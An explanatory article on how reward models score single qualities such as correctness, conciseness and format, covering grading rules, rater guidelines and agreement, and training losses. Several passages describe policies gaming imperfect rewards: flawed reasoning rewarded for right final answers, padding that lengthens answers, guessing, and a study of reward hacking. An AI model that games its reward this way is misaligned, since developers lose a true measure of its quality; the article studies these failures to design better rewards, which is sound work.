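# Reward models for specific qualities: how correctness, style and format are defined and scored

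## What a reward model for a single quality is

A reward model is a program that scores the text a language model writes. Developers use the scores to train the language model to write text that scores higher. Many reward models give one overall score, an estimate of how much people would like the text. A reward model for a single quality instead scores one property, such as whether an answer is correct, how long it is or whether it follows a required layout. Someone first has to define what counts as, for example, "correct" or "concise". Training then pushes the language model towards that written definition, which does not always match what the person had in mind.

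### Prompts, responses and rewards

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and continues it with another text, called the response. It builds the response from tokens, each a word or part of a word, and usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does, researchers call the model being trained the policy. The reward is the number a grader assigns to a response. A grader can be anything from a three-line program to another large language model.

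A score has two uses: selecting responses and training the policy. Selection is simpler. The policy writes several responses, the grader scores them, and the user sees only the best, with no change to the policy. In reinforcement learning, each update uses the scores to raise the probability of the tokens in high-scoring responses and lower the probability of the tokens in low-scoring ones. After many updates, the policy tends to write high-scoring responses at the first attempt. Selection needs extra computing time on every request, while reinforcement learning needs it during training. Some systems use both.

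"Well" and "badly" need a point of comparison, since a reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. A common solution is to have the policy write a group of responses to the same prompt and to compare each response with the rest of its group. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* report of June 2026, an unusually detailed public account of the rewards one laboratory uses, has the usual formula:

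advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread. The result is the group-relative advantage, which is the same for every token in a response. Here are the advantages for three groups of four responses to a maths problem, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. In the last group, all four answers are correct and one response earns an extra 0.1 for tidy layout.

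| Rewards | Average | Distance from average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.025 | +0.075, −0.025, −0.025, −0.025 | 0.043 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

In the first group, the policy moves towards the one correct response and away from the other three. In the second, it learns nothing because no response did better than the others. This is why Microsoft AI, which draws 128 responses per problem, trains only on problems where between 10% and 80% of them succeed. The third group has the same advantages as the first, so a layout bonus one tenth the size of the reward for a correct answer pushes the policy as hard as correctness did. Dividing by the spread has this effect whenever the responses tie on everything else.

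Some researchers, including He, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2026) in *See Every Block Once*, subtract the group average without then dividing, which would keep the bonus at a tenth of the strength.

### Why one overall score is hard to read

The best-known kind of grader is the preference reward model. Annotators choose the better of two responses to a prompt, and developers train a model to give the chosen response the higher score. The training formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score would change nothing, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

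Suppose an annotator prefers a response that is correct, long and full of headings to one that is wrong, short and plain. The dataset records only that the first response won, which could be because of its correctness, its length or its headings. From many thousands of pairs, the reward model learns whatever mixture of features best fits the annotators' choices. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a text on deep learning theory, similarly describes the score as representing whatever aspects of a response the annotators were using, on the kind of responses they happened to see.

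Those aspects may differ from the ones people name. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people first stated how much they cared about seven attributes of AI responses, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Among responses to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the seven attributes.

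People who said they cared more about an attribute did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it. The link disappeared only when Chen and colleagues measured the attribute by features of the text, so part of the finding may reflect poor text measures. The study trained no reward model on its human ratings, but a model trained on such ratings could easily learn to reward length along with quality.

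When Microsoft AI audited responses that broke its safety policy, 87.8% of them still scored 3 or more on its preference reward model's scale of 1 to 5. A response can be well written but unsafe, and the overall score was not a reliable sign of safety.

### From a quality to a number

A score for one quality can come from an ordinary program, a model trained for the purpose, or a general language model prompted with instructions for judging. Microsoft AI uses all three: it runs code against tests, trains a reward model on human preferences, and prompts language models to grade style. Whichever method they use, developers still have to decide what to reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, what to reward and by how much remains open, since a developer may also care about style, consistency or length.

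Scoring a response for a single quality involves four distinct things. The target feature is the quality the developer wants. The operational definition is the rule, test or instruction used to decide whether a response has that quality. The label is the result of applying that definition to one response, and the score is the number a grader outputs.

A response can reach the correct answer through wrong reasoning, as a school arithmetic problem shows. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person eat? There are 96 cookies, so the answer is 6. The problem comes from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 such problems that *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced along with a verifier, a model trained to grade correctness. A response that simply added four and two would also conclude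 that each person eats 6 cookies.

A reward model for correctness is meant to score whether a solution is correct. Cobbe and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct, so a response that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning is labeled "correct" even though the solution isn't. They acknowledge that some solutions do this.

The score is the verifier's estimate, from reading the problem and the solution, of the probability that the solution is correct. It might well be low for this solution, say 0.2, because adding up the numbers in the question usually gives a wrong answer. The score would then be closer to the truth than the label, which marks the solution correct. A program that only compares final answers would give the solution full marks. In reinforcement learning with that program as the reward, the nonsensical solution would earn a positive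 advantage whenever another response in the group got the answer wrong, and the policy would become a little more likely to add up the numbers in the question.

Social scientists have long dealt with this problem when turning a concept like "democracy" into a number. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) apply their framework to tests of AI systems. Researchers using it start with a broad background concept, narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument from that definition and only then take measurements. Wallach et al. think machine learning researchers tend to skip the definition and go straight from the vague concept to the instrument. The paper is about evaluation, but a reward is also a measurement, and skipping the definition is just as tempting when building a reward model.

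### One word, several rules

The right rule for judging correctness depends on the task. He et al. trained a small open model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, on several kinds of problem and used a different rule for each. The table leaves out the extra points for format that are part of the score on some tasks.

| Task | What earns the correctness reward in training | What counts as success in the final test |
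|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | The marked answer is the same string of characters as the stored one: 2 or 0 | The number in the response equals the stored whole number |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | The final expression is mathematically equivalent to the stored one: 2 or 0 | Mathematical equivalence |
| Sudoku on a 4×4 board | Share of the empty cells filled correctly: 0 to 1 | Share of the empty cells filled correctly |
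| Python programming | Share of test cases passed: 0 to 1 | Every test case passed |

If the reward requires an exact string match, a response that gives "6 cookies" when the stored answer is "6" gets no reward, so the policy learns how to format answers as well as how to do arithmetic. In harder mathematics, the same expression can be written in many ways, so exact matching would reject too many right answers.

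With partial credit, the policy can learn more from failed attempts at the puzzle. Four attempts at a board with ten empty cells might get eight, six, six and four of them right. None solves the puzzle, so an all-or-nothing rule gives all four a reward of 0, and the policy learns nothing from them. Rewarding the share of correct cells gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which puts the best attempt 0.2 above the average and the worst 0.2 below. The drawback is that the policy earns reward for boards that don't solve the puzzle.

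The coding rule makes a similar trade-off, but its training reward differs from the final evaluation. A program that passes nine out of ten tests gets 0.9 in training but counts as a failure in the evaluation. He and colleagues also trained on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A right answer earns 1, and a wrong one still earns 0.1 if the grader can find an arithmetic expression in the response, so part of what is called a correctness reward is actually a reward for format.

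These differences carry over into the published results. The model's 91.39% on sudoku is the share of cells it got right, while its 36.59% on coding is the share of problems in which its program passed every test. The paper averages both with the scores on other tasks into one figure. These scoring rules are not unusual, since those for mathematics and puzzles came from an earlier paper and the coding rule follows an open-source project. He and colleagues were studying a training technique and did not change the rewards, so their results don't show which definition of "correct" works best.

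### How the reward came apart

Cobbe and colleagues trained an early grader for a single quality, correctness. They had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained the grader, which they called a verifier, on those labels. They used its scores only to choose among solutions. For each new problem, the verifier ranked 100 solutions and the system returned the top one. This helped about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. With the smaller of their two main models, accuracy rose until there were about 400 solutions to choose from and then fell. They attribute the drop to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which start to turn up when the search is wide enough.

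For conversation, the usual approach was still a single score. In 2022 Anthropic trained its assistant with one reward model for all human feedback. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presented Sparrow, a DeepMind system with two reward models. One was a preference reward model, and the other estimated the probability that a conversation had broken a particular rule from a set of 23, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Raters provided the labels for the rule model by judging one rule at a time. Sparrow used the scores to choose the best of eight responses and to train with reinforcement learning, where small programs added rewards for validity and conciseness.

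When Glaese and colleagues trained the system on the preference score alone, people liked its responses much more often, but it also broke more rules. Training on both scores reduced the violations, and people still preferred the responses to those of the untrained system.

Meta split the reward differently a year later, training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety (*Llama 2*, 2023). Meta reasoned that the two qualities sometimes conflict and that a single model would have difficulty learning both. Annotators still chose between two responses, but they had separate instructions for each quality. On the helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model matched the annotators' choices 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was much smaller on the safety comparisons, with 64.5% for the safety model and 62.8% for the helpfulness model. These results modestly support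 the split, but they aren't a clean test of it because each model also trained on some of the other's data.

Other work collected several ratings of the same response. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) traces this approach from the HelpSteer datasets, in which annotators rated each response on several attributes, to ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 attributes and learns how to weight them for each prompt. The paper's own grader produces five scores and takes their unweighted average, which shows how much each score contributed.

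By 2026 a laboratory's reward could have many parts. Microsoft AI starts with a reward for the task, adds one for reasoning in English and, for most of the training, subtracts a penalty for length. The task reward comes from comparing the answer with a stored one in mathematics, and from running tests in coding. For conversation, it combines prompted judges for safety, honesty and style, programs that check instructions such as "use fewer than 10 words", and a preference reward model that scores the response overall. The weights and priorities of these components vary with the prompt.

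## Defining a quality and getting people to rate it consistently

Raters can reasonably disagree about whether a response is correct if it gets every fact right but ignores half the question. Developers therefore write guidelines that settle such cases and describe what each rating means, and these guidelines serve as the operational definition of the quality.

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA released 37,120 rated responses along with an unusually full set of rating guidelines. They wanted the data to show why a response was good, which preferences alone do not. Raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes.

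| Attribute | What the rater judges | Rating of 0 | Rating of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the response is overall | Misses what the user wanted | Fully meets the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Whether it is free of mistakes and covers everything the prompt required | All wrong, or no attempt at the task | No errors and no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | Whether it is clear and consistent, without contradiction or repetition | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
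| Complexity | How advanced the language is | Children can understand it | An expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | How wordy it is, given what the prompt calls for | As short as it can be | Long-winded or full of extra detail |

For the last two attributes, a score of 4 is neither better nor worse than a 0, so a developer who wants to use the verbosity score to reward conciseness still has to decide how short is best.

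One of NVIDIA's own models wrote four responses to each prompt. About 200 people in the United States rated the responses after taking a training course and a test on 35 sample responses. Each response had one rater, who did not compare it with the other three. Wang and colleagues chose ratings because the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of ratings. Four responses need four ratings or six comparisons, but ten need ten ratings or 45 comparisons.

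### A true answer that scores 1 for correctness

HelpSteer's "correctness" requires a response to contain no mistakes or made-up information and to cover "everything required in the instruction". The guidelines include an example of a response that meets only the first requirement.

The prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a short passage about blue light. According to the passage, blue light occurs naturally, doctors link short-wavelength light to eye damage, and computer and television screens give off more blue light than most electronics. One sample response just repeats the opening sentence, that blue light is naturally present in light, including sunlight. The response contains nothing false, but it scores 1 for correctness under the guidelines, along with 4 for coherence and 0 for helpfulness.

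The response scored 1, the rating for responses that are "mostly wrong or incomplete", because it leaves out the eye damage and the screens, which make up most of the passage. A 4 requires all necessary details, and a 3 allows only "a small amount of missing information". A 2 is for a mixture of right and wrong information, with the task done moderately well. A 0 would mean that everything was false or that the response hadn't attempted the task.

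A summary that covered the whole passage but got most of it wrong would also score 1, so nobody could tell from the label which fault the response had.

The combined definition also affects how much reward a policy gains by guessing. Suppose only one minor detail in a policy's answer is uncertain, and the reward is the rating. If the policy leaves the detail out, it gets a 3. If it includes the detail, it gets a 4 when the guess is right and a 2 when the guess is wrong, because a 3 allows no false information. Guessing therefore raises the expected reward whenever the guess is more likely right than wrong. If correctness meant only the absence of errors, leaving the detail out would not lower the rating, so guessing would never raise the expected reward.

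NVIDIA's second dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), still combines correctness and completeness in one rating, but its published guidelines make this clearer by calling the attribute "Correctness/Completeness". The five rating levels are almost unchanged from the first dataset. Raters can also tick separate boxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information and missing key information. A developer could use these boxes to separate the two requirements, but the reward models in the paper predict only the 0-to-4 ratings.

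### How far raters agree

If a response has only one rating, there is no way to tell whether that rating is typical. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators and collected at least three ratings for each response, plus two more if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. Each annotator rated two responses to the same prompt one after the other, to make the ratings more consistent with each other.

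Agreement between annotators was poor at first. Wang and colleagues worked with the company that supplied the annotators to clarify borderline cases, such as whether coherence ratings should reflect earlier turns of a conversation. They also kept only the three ratings that agreed most, removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest, and dropped prompts where the helpfulness ratings were still more than 2 points apart. The final dataset excludes about half of all the annotations and has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts.

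Some of the improvement comes from discarding disagreement. If five people rate a response 4, 4, 3, 1 and 1, the published rating is based on the first three and leaves out the two people who thought the response was bad. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) gives a better estimate of a single HelpSteer2 rater's reliability by comparing one annotator with the others.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data | Reliability of one rater | Standard deviation of the final ratings |
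|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 1.27 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 1.27 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

The agreement figures are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The version used here penalises large gaps between ratings much more than small ones. Reliability ranges from 0, when ratings reflect only the raters' quirks and mistakes, to 1, when they reflect only differences between responses.

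A single person's rating of correctness is more than twice as reliable as their rating of coherence. Averaging three people's ratings raises reliability to 0.84 for correctness but only 0.51 for coherence, by the standard formula 3r / (1 + 2r), where r is the reliability of one person's rating.

Coherence ratings may be unreliable more because they vary so little than because of vague wording. The less the ratings of an attribute vary, the less reliable they tend to be. The average coherence rating is 3.64 out of 4, so raters have few real differences to detect, and their mistakes make up more of the variation. Whichever the cause, a grader trained on single coherence ratings is trained mostly on noise.

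About 64% of the variation in complexity ratings comes from differences between prompts, compared with 2% for helpfulness. A technical question tends to get a technical answer whichever model writes it. Training that compares responses to the same prompt can't use this variation.

The guidelines define verbosity relative to what the user expects, which makes it harder to rate than it sounds. In one sample, the prompt asks a yes-or-no question. The response "No" gets a 0, and an eight-word sentence gets a 2, the rating for average length. A word count would be perfectly consistent, but it wouldn't account for the user's expectations.

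Correctness and helpfulness have nearly identical rows in the table, and their ratings are strongly correlated, at 0.85 in the first dataset and 0.94 in the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that facts matter more to helpfulness now that almost every response is coherent. The broad definition of correctness probably contributes too, since a response that makes no mistakes and does everything the prompt asked needs little else to be helpful.

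Raters may also be recording one overall impression twice, as both helpfulness and correctness. One panel's helpfulness and correctness ratings correlate at 0.94, which is higher than the correlation expected between two separate panels' helpfulness ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the reliability of a single helpfulness rating at 0.48, 0.62 or 0.78, depending on the method, so the helpfulness ratings of two three-person panels would be expected to correlate at between 0.73 and 0.91.

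### Marking errors instead of rating responses

Earlier in 2023, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had kept the two halves of "correctness" apart. Their raters read a question, some Wikipedia passages and a language model's answer, and marked the stretches of text, or spans, that contained errors. There were three categories:

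- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence
- facts that the passages contradict or do not mention
- missing information, which applies to the answer as a whole

A true statement that isn't in the passages counts as a factual error. If a span was both irrelevant and false, raters marked it only as irrelevant. This keeps the categories from overlapping, but the factual label doesn't cover false statements in irrelevant text.

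Two raters seldom marked exactly the same words, but they agreed much more often on whether a piece of text contained an error, so Wu and colleagues turned the marked spans into yes-or-no labels. They labeled irrelevance for each sub-sentence (a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons), factual errors for each sentence, and missing information for each answer. Raters agreed on 83%, 92% and 85% of these labels, respectively. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Because 75% of the answers had missing information, two people guessing at that rate would agree about 63% of the time. On the kappa scale, which corrects for chance agreement, 85% is roughly 0.6.

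Each category had its own reward model. The relevance model gave +1 or −1 to each sub-sentence, and the factuality model did the same for each sentence. The completeness model gave the whole answer a single score. It was trained on comparisons because earlier research had found them more reliable for judging a full text. The policy, a small model called T5-large, was trained on a weighted sum of the three models' scores.

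For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained another copy with a reward model based on preferences from the same group of raters. Both methods reduced factual errors, but the three-part reward reduced them more. The preference-trained copy produced more irrelevance, repetition and incoherence than before training. People found the answers from the three-part reward more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. They also rated these answers better overall in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, a smaller lead, even though the other copy had been trained on overall quality.

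Removing one reward model at a time showed the effect of each. One question was how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that sank in 2012. The passages give only the total cost of the disaster, about $2 billion, including compensation and scrapping. A policy trained without the factuality model gave that figure as the cost of raising the ship, which is a direct and relevant answer that the passages don't support.

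Later researchers used such marks differently. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) trained translation models directly on marked errors. In *Text2Grad* (2025), the language model GPT-4o, rather than people, marked up to two good and two poor phrases in each summary.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to mark the parts of a response they liked and disliked and to tick reasons. A language model then rewrote the disliked spans one by one, and each new version became the preferred half of a training pair. Marking spans and ticking reasons took raters only 9% longer than choosing between two responses. In a small test with 40 prompts, human judges preferred the resulting model to one trained on ordinary choices. The reasons guide the rewriting, but the training pairs record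 only that one version is better, so they no longer separate the qualities.

Raters in that study showed negligible agreement on which exact spans to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the raters may not have disagreed, because nobody had asked them to mark every good and bad feature. For the same reason, an unmarked sentence can't safely be labelled "no error". Wu and colleagues could label unmarked text that way because they had told raters to mark every error they found.

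### What each kind of label loses

Ratings on a short scale lose small differences. For 57 of the 378 prompts that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used from the first HelpSteer dataset, all four responses had the same helpfulness rating. If those ratings were the reward, the policy would learn nothing from these prompts. NVIDIA also released direct preferences between the paired responses in HelpSteer2. Of the 6,667 training pairs with a clear preference, 1,052 had tied helpfulness ratings, and in 121 the preferred response had the lower rating.

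Comparisons pick up more of these differences but don't record how good each response is. The better of two false answers gets the same label as the better of two true ones. This is enough to choose among responses to one prompt, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough to use.

A rating for a whole response also doesn't show where the fault is. One false sentence in a long answer lowers the same number as general vagueness would, so the grader has to learn the cause from many examples. Labelling spans of text records the location, but some faults, such as missing information, have no location in the text, so Wu and colleagues labelled missing information for the whole answer.

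Yes-or-no labels don't record how serious an error is, so a date that is off by one day counts the same as an invented treaty. A scale can show the difference, but raters then have to decide for themselves how much missing information counts as "a small amount".

Adding up many yes-or-no verdicts gives some measure of degree, but it also makes the score depend on length. In Wu and colleagues' main setup, every sentence that passed the factuality model added 0.5 to the reward, so an answer could score higher just by including more true sentences. The relevance model penalised padding by deducting 0.3 for each irrelevant sub-sentence. When they removed the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages and its answers became 76% longer. The completeness reward probably contributed to this, since it also favours including more.

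## How labels become a score

A trained grader usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers add a small output layer that turns the model's internal state into a number, then train the model on labelled responses. A formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the label, and training adjusts the model to make the loss small on average. What the number means depends on the loss, so if two graders are trained on the same responses with different losses, their scores can mean different things.

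### Comparisons

Most preference reward models use the Bradley-Terry loss. It rests on a formula for the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability that the annotator chooses A is 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. It is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the other's.

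Only the difference between two scores counts, so a single score means nothing. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) tested a grader of this kind on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that such a score is not a probability of being correct, and that converting it to a probability takes a separate step.

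The basic loss also does not depend on how much better the chosen response is. HelpSteer2 annotators rated the strength of each preference from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Under the guidelines, a correct answer is much better than an incorrect one, while "slightly better" is for pairs that are equally correct and differ in something like clarity or formatting. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference therefore makes a difference in correctness count three times as much as a small difference in formatting. This weighting raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 91.5% to 92.7%.

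Another version of the loss, which Meta had used for Llama 2, subtracts the preference strength from the score difference, so a stronger preference requires a wider gap. With this version, the result stayed at 91.5%. It assigns the same loss when a much better response scores one point higher than the alternative as when a slightly better response scores one point lower, although only the second is a mistake.

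Some pairs of responses have no winner. One example in the guidelines asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two responses are 8 pm and 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. The guidelines tell annotators to mark that neither response is valid. The Bradley-Terry loss cannot represent that verdict, and Wang and colleagues excluded such pairs from the training data. The trained grader would still score both answers, almost certainly one higher than the other.

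*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives when Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a set of preferences exactly. They can't reproduce circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But they can exactly reproduce a consistent habit of choosing familiar formats or concise answers, even if that habit leads annotators to pick responses they would have rejected on a careful reading. A good fit to the annotators' choices is therefore not evidence that the grader has learned the intended quality.

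### Ratings

When the labels are ratings, the grader can predict them directly. The usual loss is the squared error:

loss = (predicted rating − annotators' rating)²

NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward has five outputs, one for each HelpSteer2 attribute, and training reduces the squared error across all five. If annotators rated a response 1 for correctness, a prediction of 2 has a loss of 1 and a prediction of 3 has a loss of 4. The outputs share the language model and differ only in the last layer. A developer who wants a single reward still has to decide how to weight the five outputs.

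These scores keep the meaning of the rating scale. A predicted correctness of 3 means roughly what the guidelines say a 3 means, so a developer can discard every response scored below 3, a cutoff that would make no sense with Bradley-Terry scores.

The prediction is an average over possible scores, though. Suppose the grader gives a short answer equal chances of being entirely right, which would earn a 4, and entirely wrong, which would earn a 0. Predicting 2 then gives the lowest expected loss. But the guidelines reserve a 2 for responses that mix right and wrong information, so a predicted 2 can mean either that the response is mixed or that the grader is uncertain whether it's right.

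### Ratings and comparisons on the same responses

Earlier studies could not show which kind of label makes a better grader, because their datasets also differed in prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues had both kinds of label for the same responses and trained versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model on each kind.

| Training | Average accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on maths and coding |
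|---|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4% | 95.1% |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| Comparisons, basic loss | 91.5% | 97.9% |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons multiplied by strength | 93.7% | 96.7% |

The best rating model and the best comparison model are only 0.3 points apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that the type of label matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in it. They picked the training settings and the final version of each model by its RewardBench score, so gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

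RewardBench also tests only whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. The main advantage of a rating model is a scale with a fixed meaning, and the model could lose that without its RewardBench score falling. Both of the best models learned an overall judgement, helpfulness in one case and general preference in the other, so the comparison doesn't show which label works best for a single quality such as correctness.

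*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a grader on both kinds of label at once. The grader is a shared language model with two output layers, one for a comparison score and one for attribute ratings. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparison dataset plus the squared error on the ratings dataset, and the two datasets don't need to contain the same responses.

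They tested whether this would reduce reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving the quality that the score was meant to measure. They trained a small policy, Gemma 2B, on prompts from a different source than the grader's training data, and used a larger reward model's scores in place of human judgement. With the joint grader, those scores rose steadily both in reinforcement learning and when the grader picked the best of up to 405 responses. Two earlier methods for preventing reward hacking each failed one of these tests. The larger model's scores fell in reinforcement learning with the method that scores length separately, and in the best-of-405 test with the method that also trains the grader to write text.

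With graders built on a stronger model, Mistral 7B, the ordinary comparison grader showed no clear reward hacking either, although the joint grader still did better. The protection may therefore matter most for weak graders. The stand-in for human judges is itself a flawed reward model, so people might have judged the responses differently.

Joint training improved both of the grader's outputs on RewardBench. These results are for the smaller of the two training sets that Zhang and colleagues tried.

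| RewardBench category | Comparison score, Gemma 2B: alone → joint | Average of attribute ratings, Mistral 7B: alone → joint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.7 → 96.1 | 71.8 → 94.4 |
| Difficult chat | 37.5 → 44.1 | 60.1 → 61.8 |
| Safety | 66.2 → 81.1 | 54.3 → 83.6 |
| Maths and coding | 58.4 → 62.7 | 78.0 → 79.7 |
| Average | 64.2 → 71.0 | 66.0 → 79.9 |

Much of the improvement is in safety. The gains are 4.3 points in maths and 1.7 in coding, where the better response is the correct one. Joint training seems to make the scoring of overall quality more robust, but it helps less with scoring correctness.

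### Right or wrong

An outcome reward model learns from labels that mark a whole response as correct or incorrect. In the version that Lambert treats as standard, the model outputs a probability p of correctness after every token, and each token has its own loss, known as cross-entropy:

loss = −log(p) if the response is correct, −log(1 − p) if it is wrong

For a correct response, the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.2. Training averages the loss over all the tokens in the response, and every token has the same label. In the cookie problem, the solution that added four and two and happened to reach the right answer would be labeled correct at every token, so training would raise p even at the step that makes no sense. Process reward models avoid this by labeling each step separately.

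Near the start of a response, the grader has little input beyond the problem, so it minimizes its loss by predicting how often the training responses to such a problem were correct. Later tokens let it improve that estimate. The final score is the probability that a response like this one would be labeled "correct", given the mix of right and wrong responses in the training data. If the policy later becomes much better at the task than the model that wrote those responses, the probabilities may be too low.

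The two wrong answers about Singapore show how much the score depends on the loss. Suppose an annotator had to choose between them and picked 10 pm.

| Label | What training aims for |
|---|---|
| Comparison | 10 pm scores higher than 8 pm, at any level |
| Correctness rating | Both score 0 out of 4 |
| Right or wrong | Both have a probability of 0 |

A policy trained on the comparison score would learn to answer 10 pm. Training on either of the other two labels would favor neither answer if the grader's scores were equal, but they rarely are. If an outcome reward model gives the answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and these are the only two responses in the group, the group-relative advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one answer had been right and the other wrong. A developer can avoid this by rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 before calculating the advantages, or by not dividing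 by the spread, which keeps the advantages at +0.005 and −0.005.

### A yes-or-no question about a named quality

All the graders so far have their target feature built in by training. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, trained a grader that reads the name of the quality along with the prompt and the response. It answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the response has that quality, and the reward is:

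reward = log(probability of "Yes") − log(probability of "No")

If the grader assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No", the reward is 2.2. A reward of 0 means that the two answers are equally likely, so zero has a definite meaning, unlike in a Bradley-Terry score.

The labels came from feedback that human annotators wrote about responses. A language model extracted principles from the feedback, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", judged whether the annotator said the response met each one, and quoted the supporting words. Wang and colleagues dropped cases where a response partly met a principle, because "partly" could mean 10% or 90%. They also dropped principles that the other annotators of the same response hadn't raised in similar words. This cut about 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked a sample, and their majority verdict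 matched the extracted label 88.9% of the time.

This grader was more accurate on two benchmarks than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. On RM-Bench, which covers chat, maths, coding and safety, its accuracy was 83.6%, against 78.5% for the Bradley-Terry model. On JudgeBench, which tests judgements of correctness, it was 76.3%, against 68.9%.

Part of this lead comes from extra information, since Wang and colleagues gave the grader the principle that best described each part of the test. When they used "accuracy of information" for every part, the grader's accuracy fell to 81.9% on RM-Bench and 70.9% on JudgeBench. It still beat the Bradley-Terry model, but by less.

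PrincipleBench tests other qualities using 487 pairs in which three annotators agreed that only one response met a given principle. The yes-or-no grader scored higher than the Bradley-Terry model on clarity (90.6% against 84.4%) and on avoiding repetition (100% against 89.7%), but slightly lower on accuracy (89.4% against 91.5%). Naming the quality seems to help most when a general preference only weakly reflects it.

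A developer can switch this grader from clarity to relevance by changing a few words, without retraining it. The grader still learned what those words mean from its training data, so it gives high clarity scores to the kind of text that annotators tended to praise as clear.

### The probability of a top rating

Microsoft AI also takes its reward from the probability of a token, but uses it to score overall preference. Its preference reward model reads a conversation followed by several responses, and is trained to write a rating from 1 to 5 for each response. Putting the responses together helps keep the ratings on a consistent scale, but the model writes the ratings one after another, which makes every rating after the first noisier.

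Microsoft AI therefore runs the model once for every rotation of the order. With three responses, the orders are ABC, BCA and CAB. Each response comes first in one run, and the model produces only that response's rating. The reward is the probability that this rating is a 5. Microsoft AI found that this gave a steadier training signal than the alternatives it considered.

Taking the probability of a 5 is different from taking the expected rating, as two made-up responses show.

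| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Expected rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4.1 | 0.30 |
| Response B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.0 | 0.45 |

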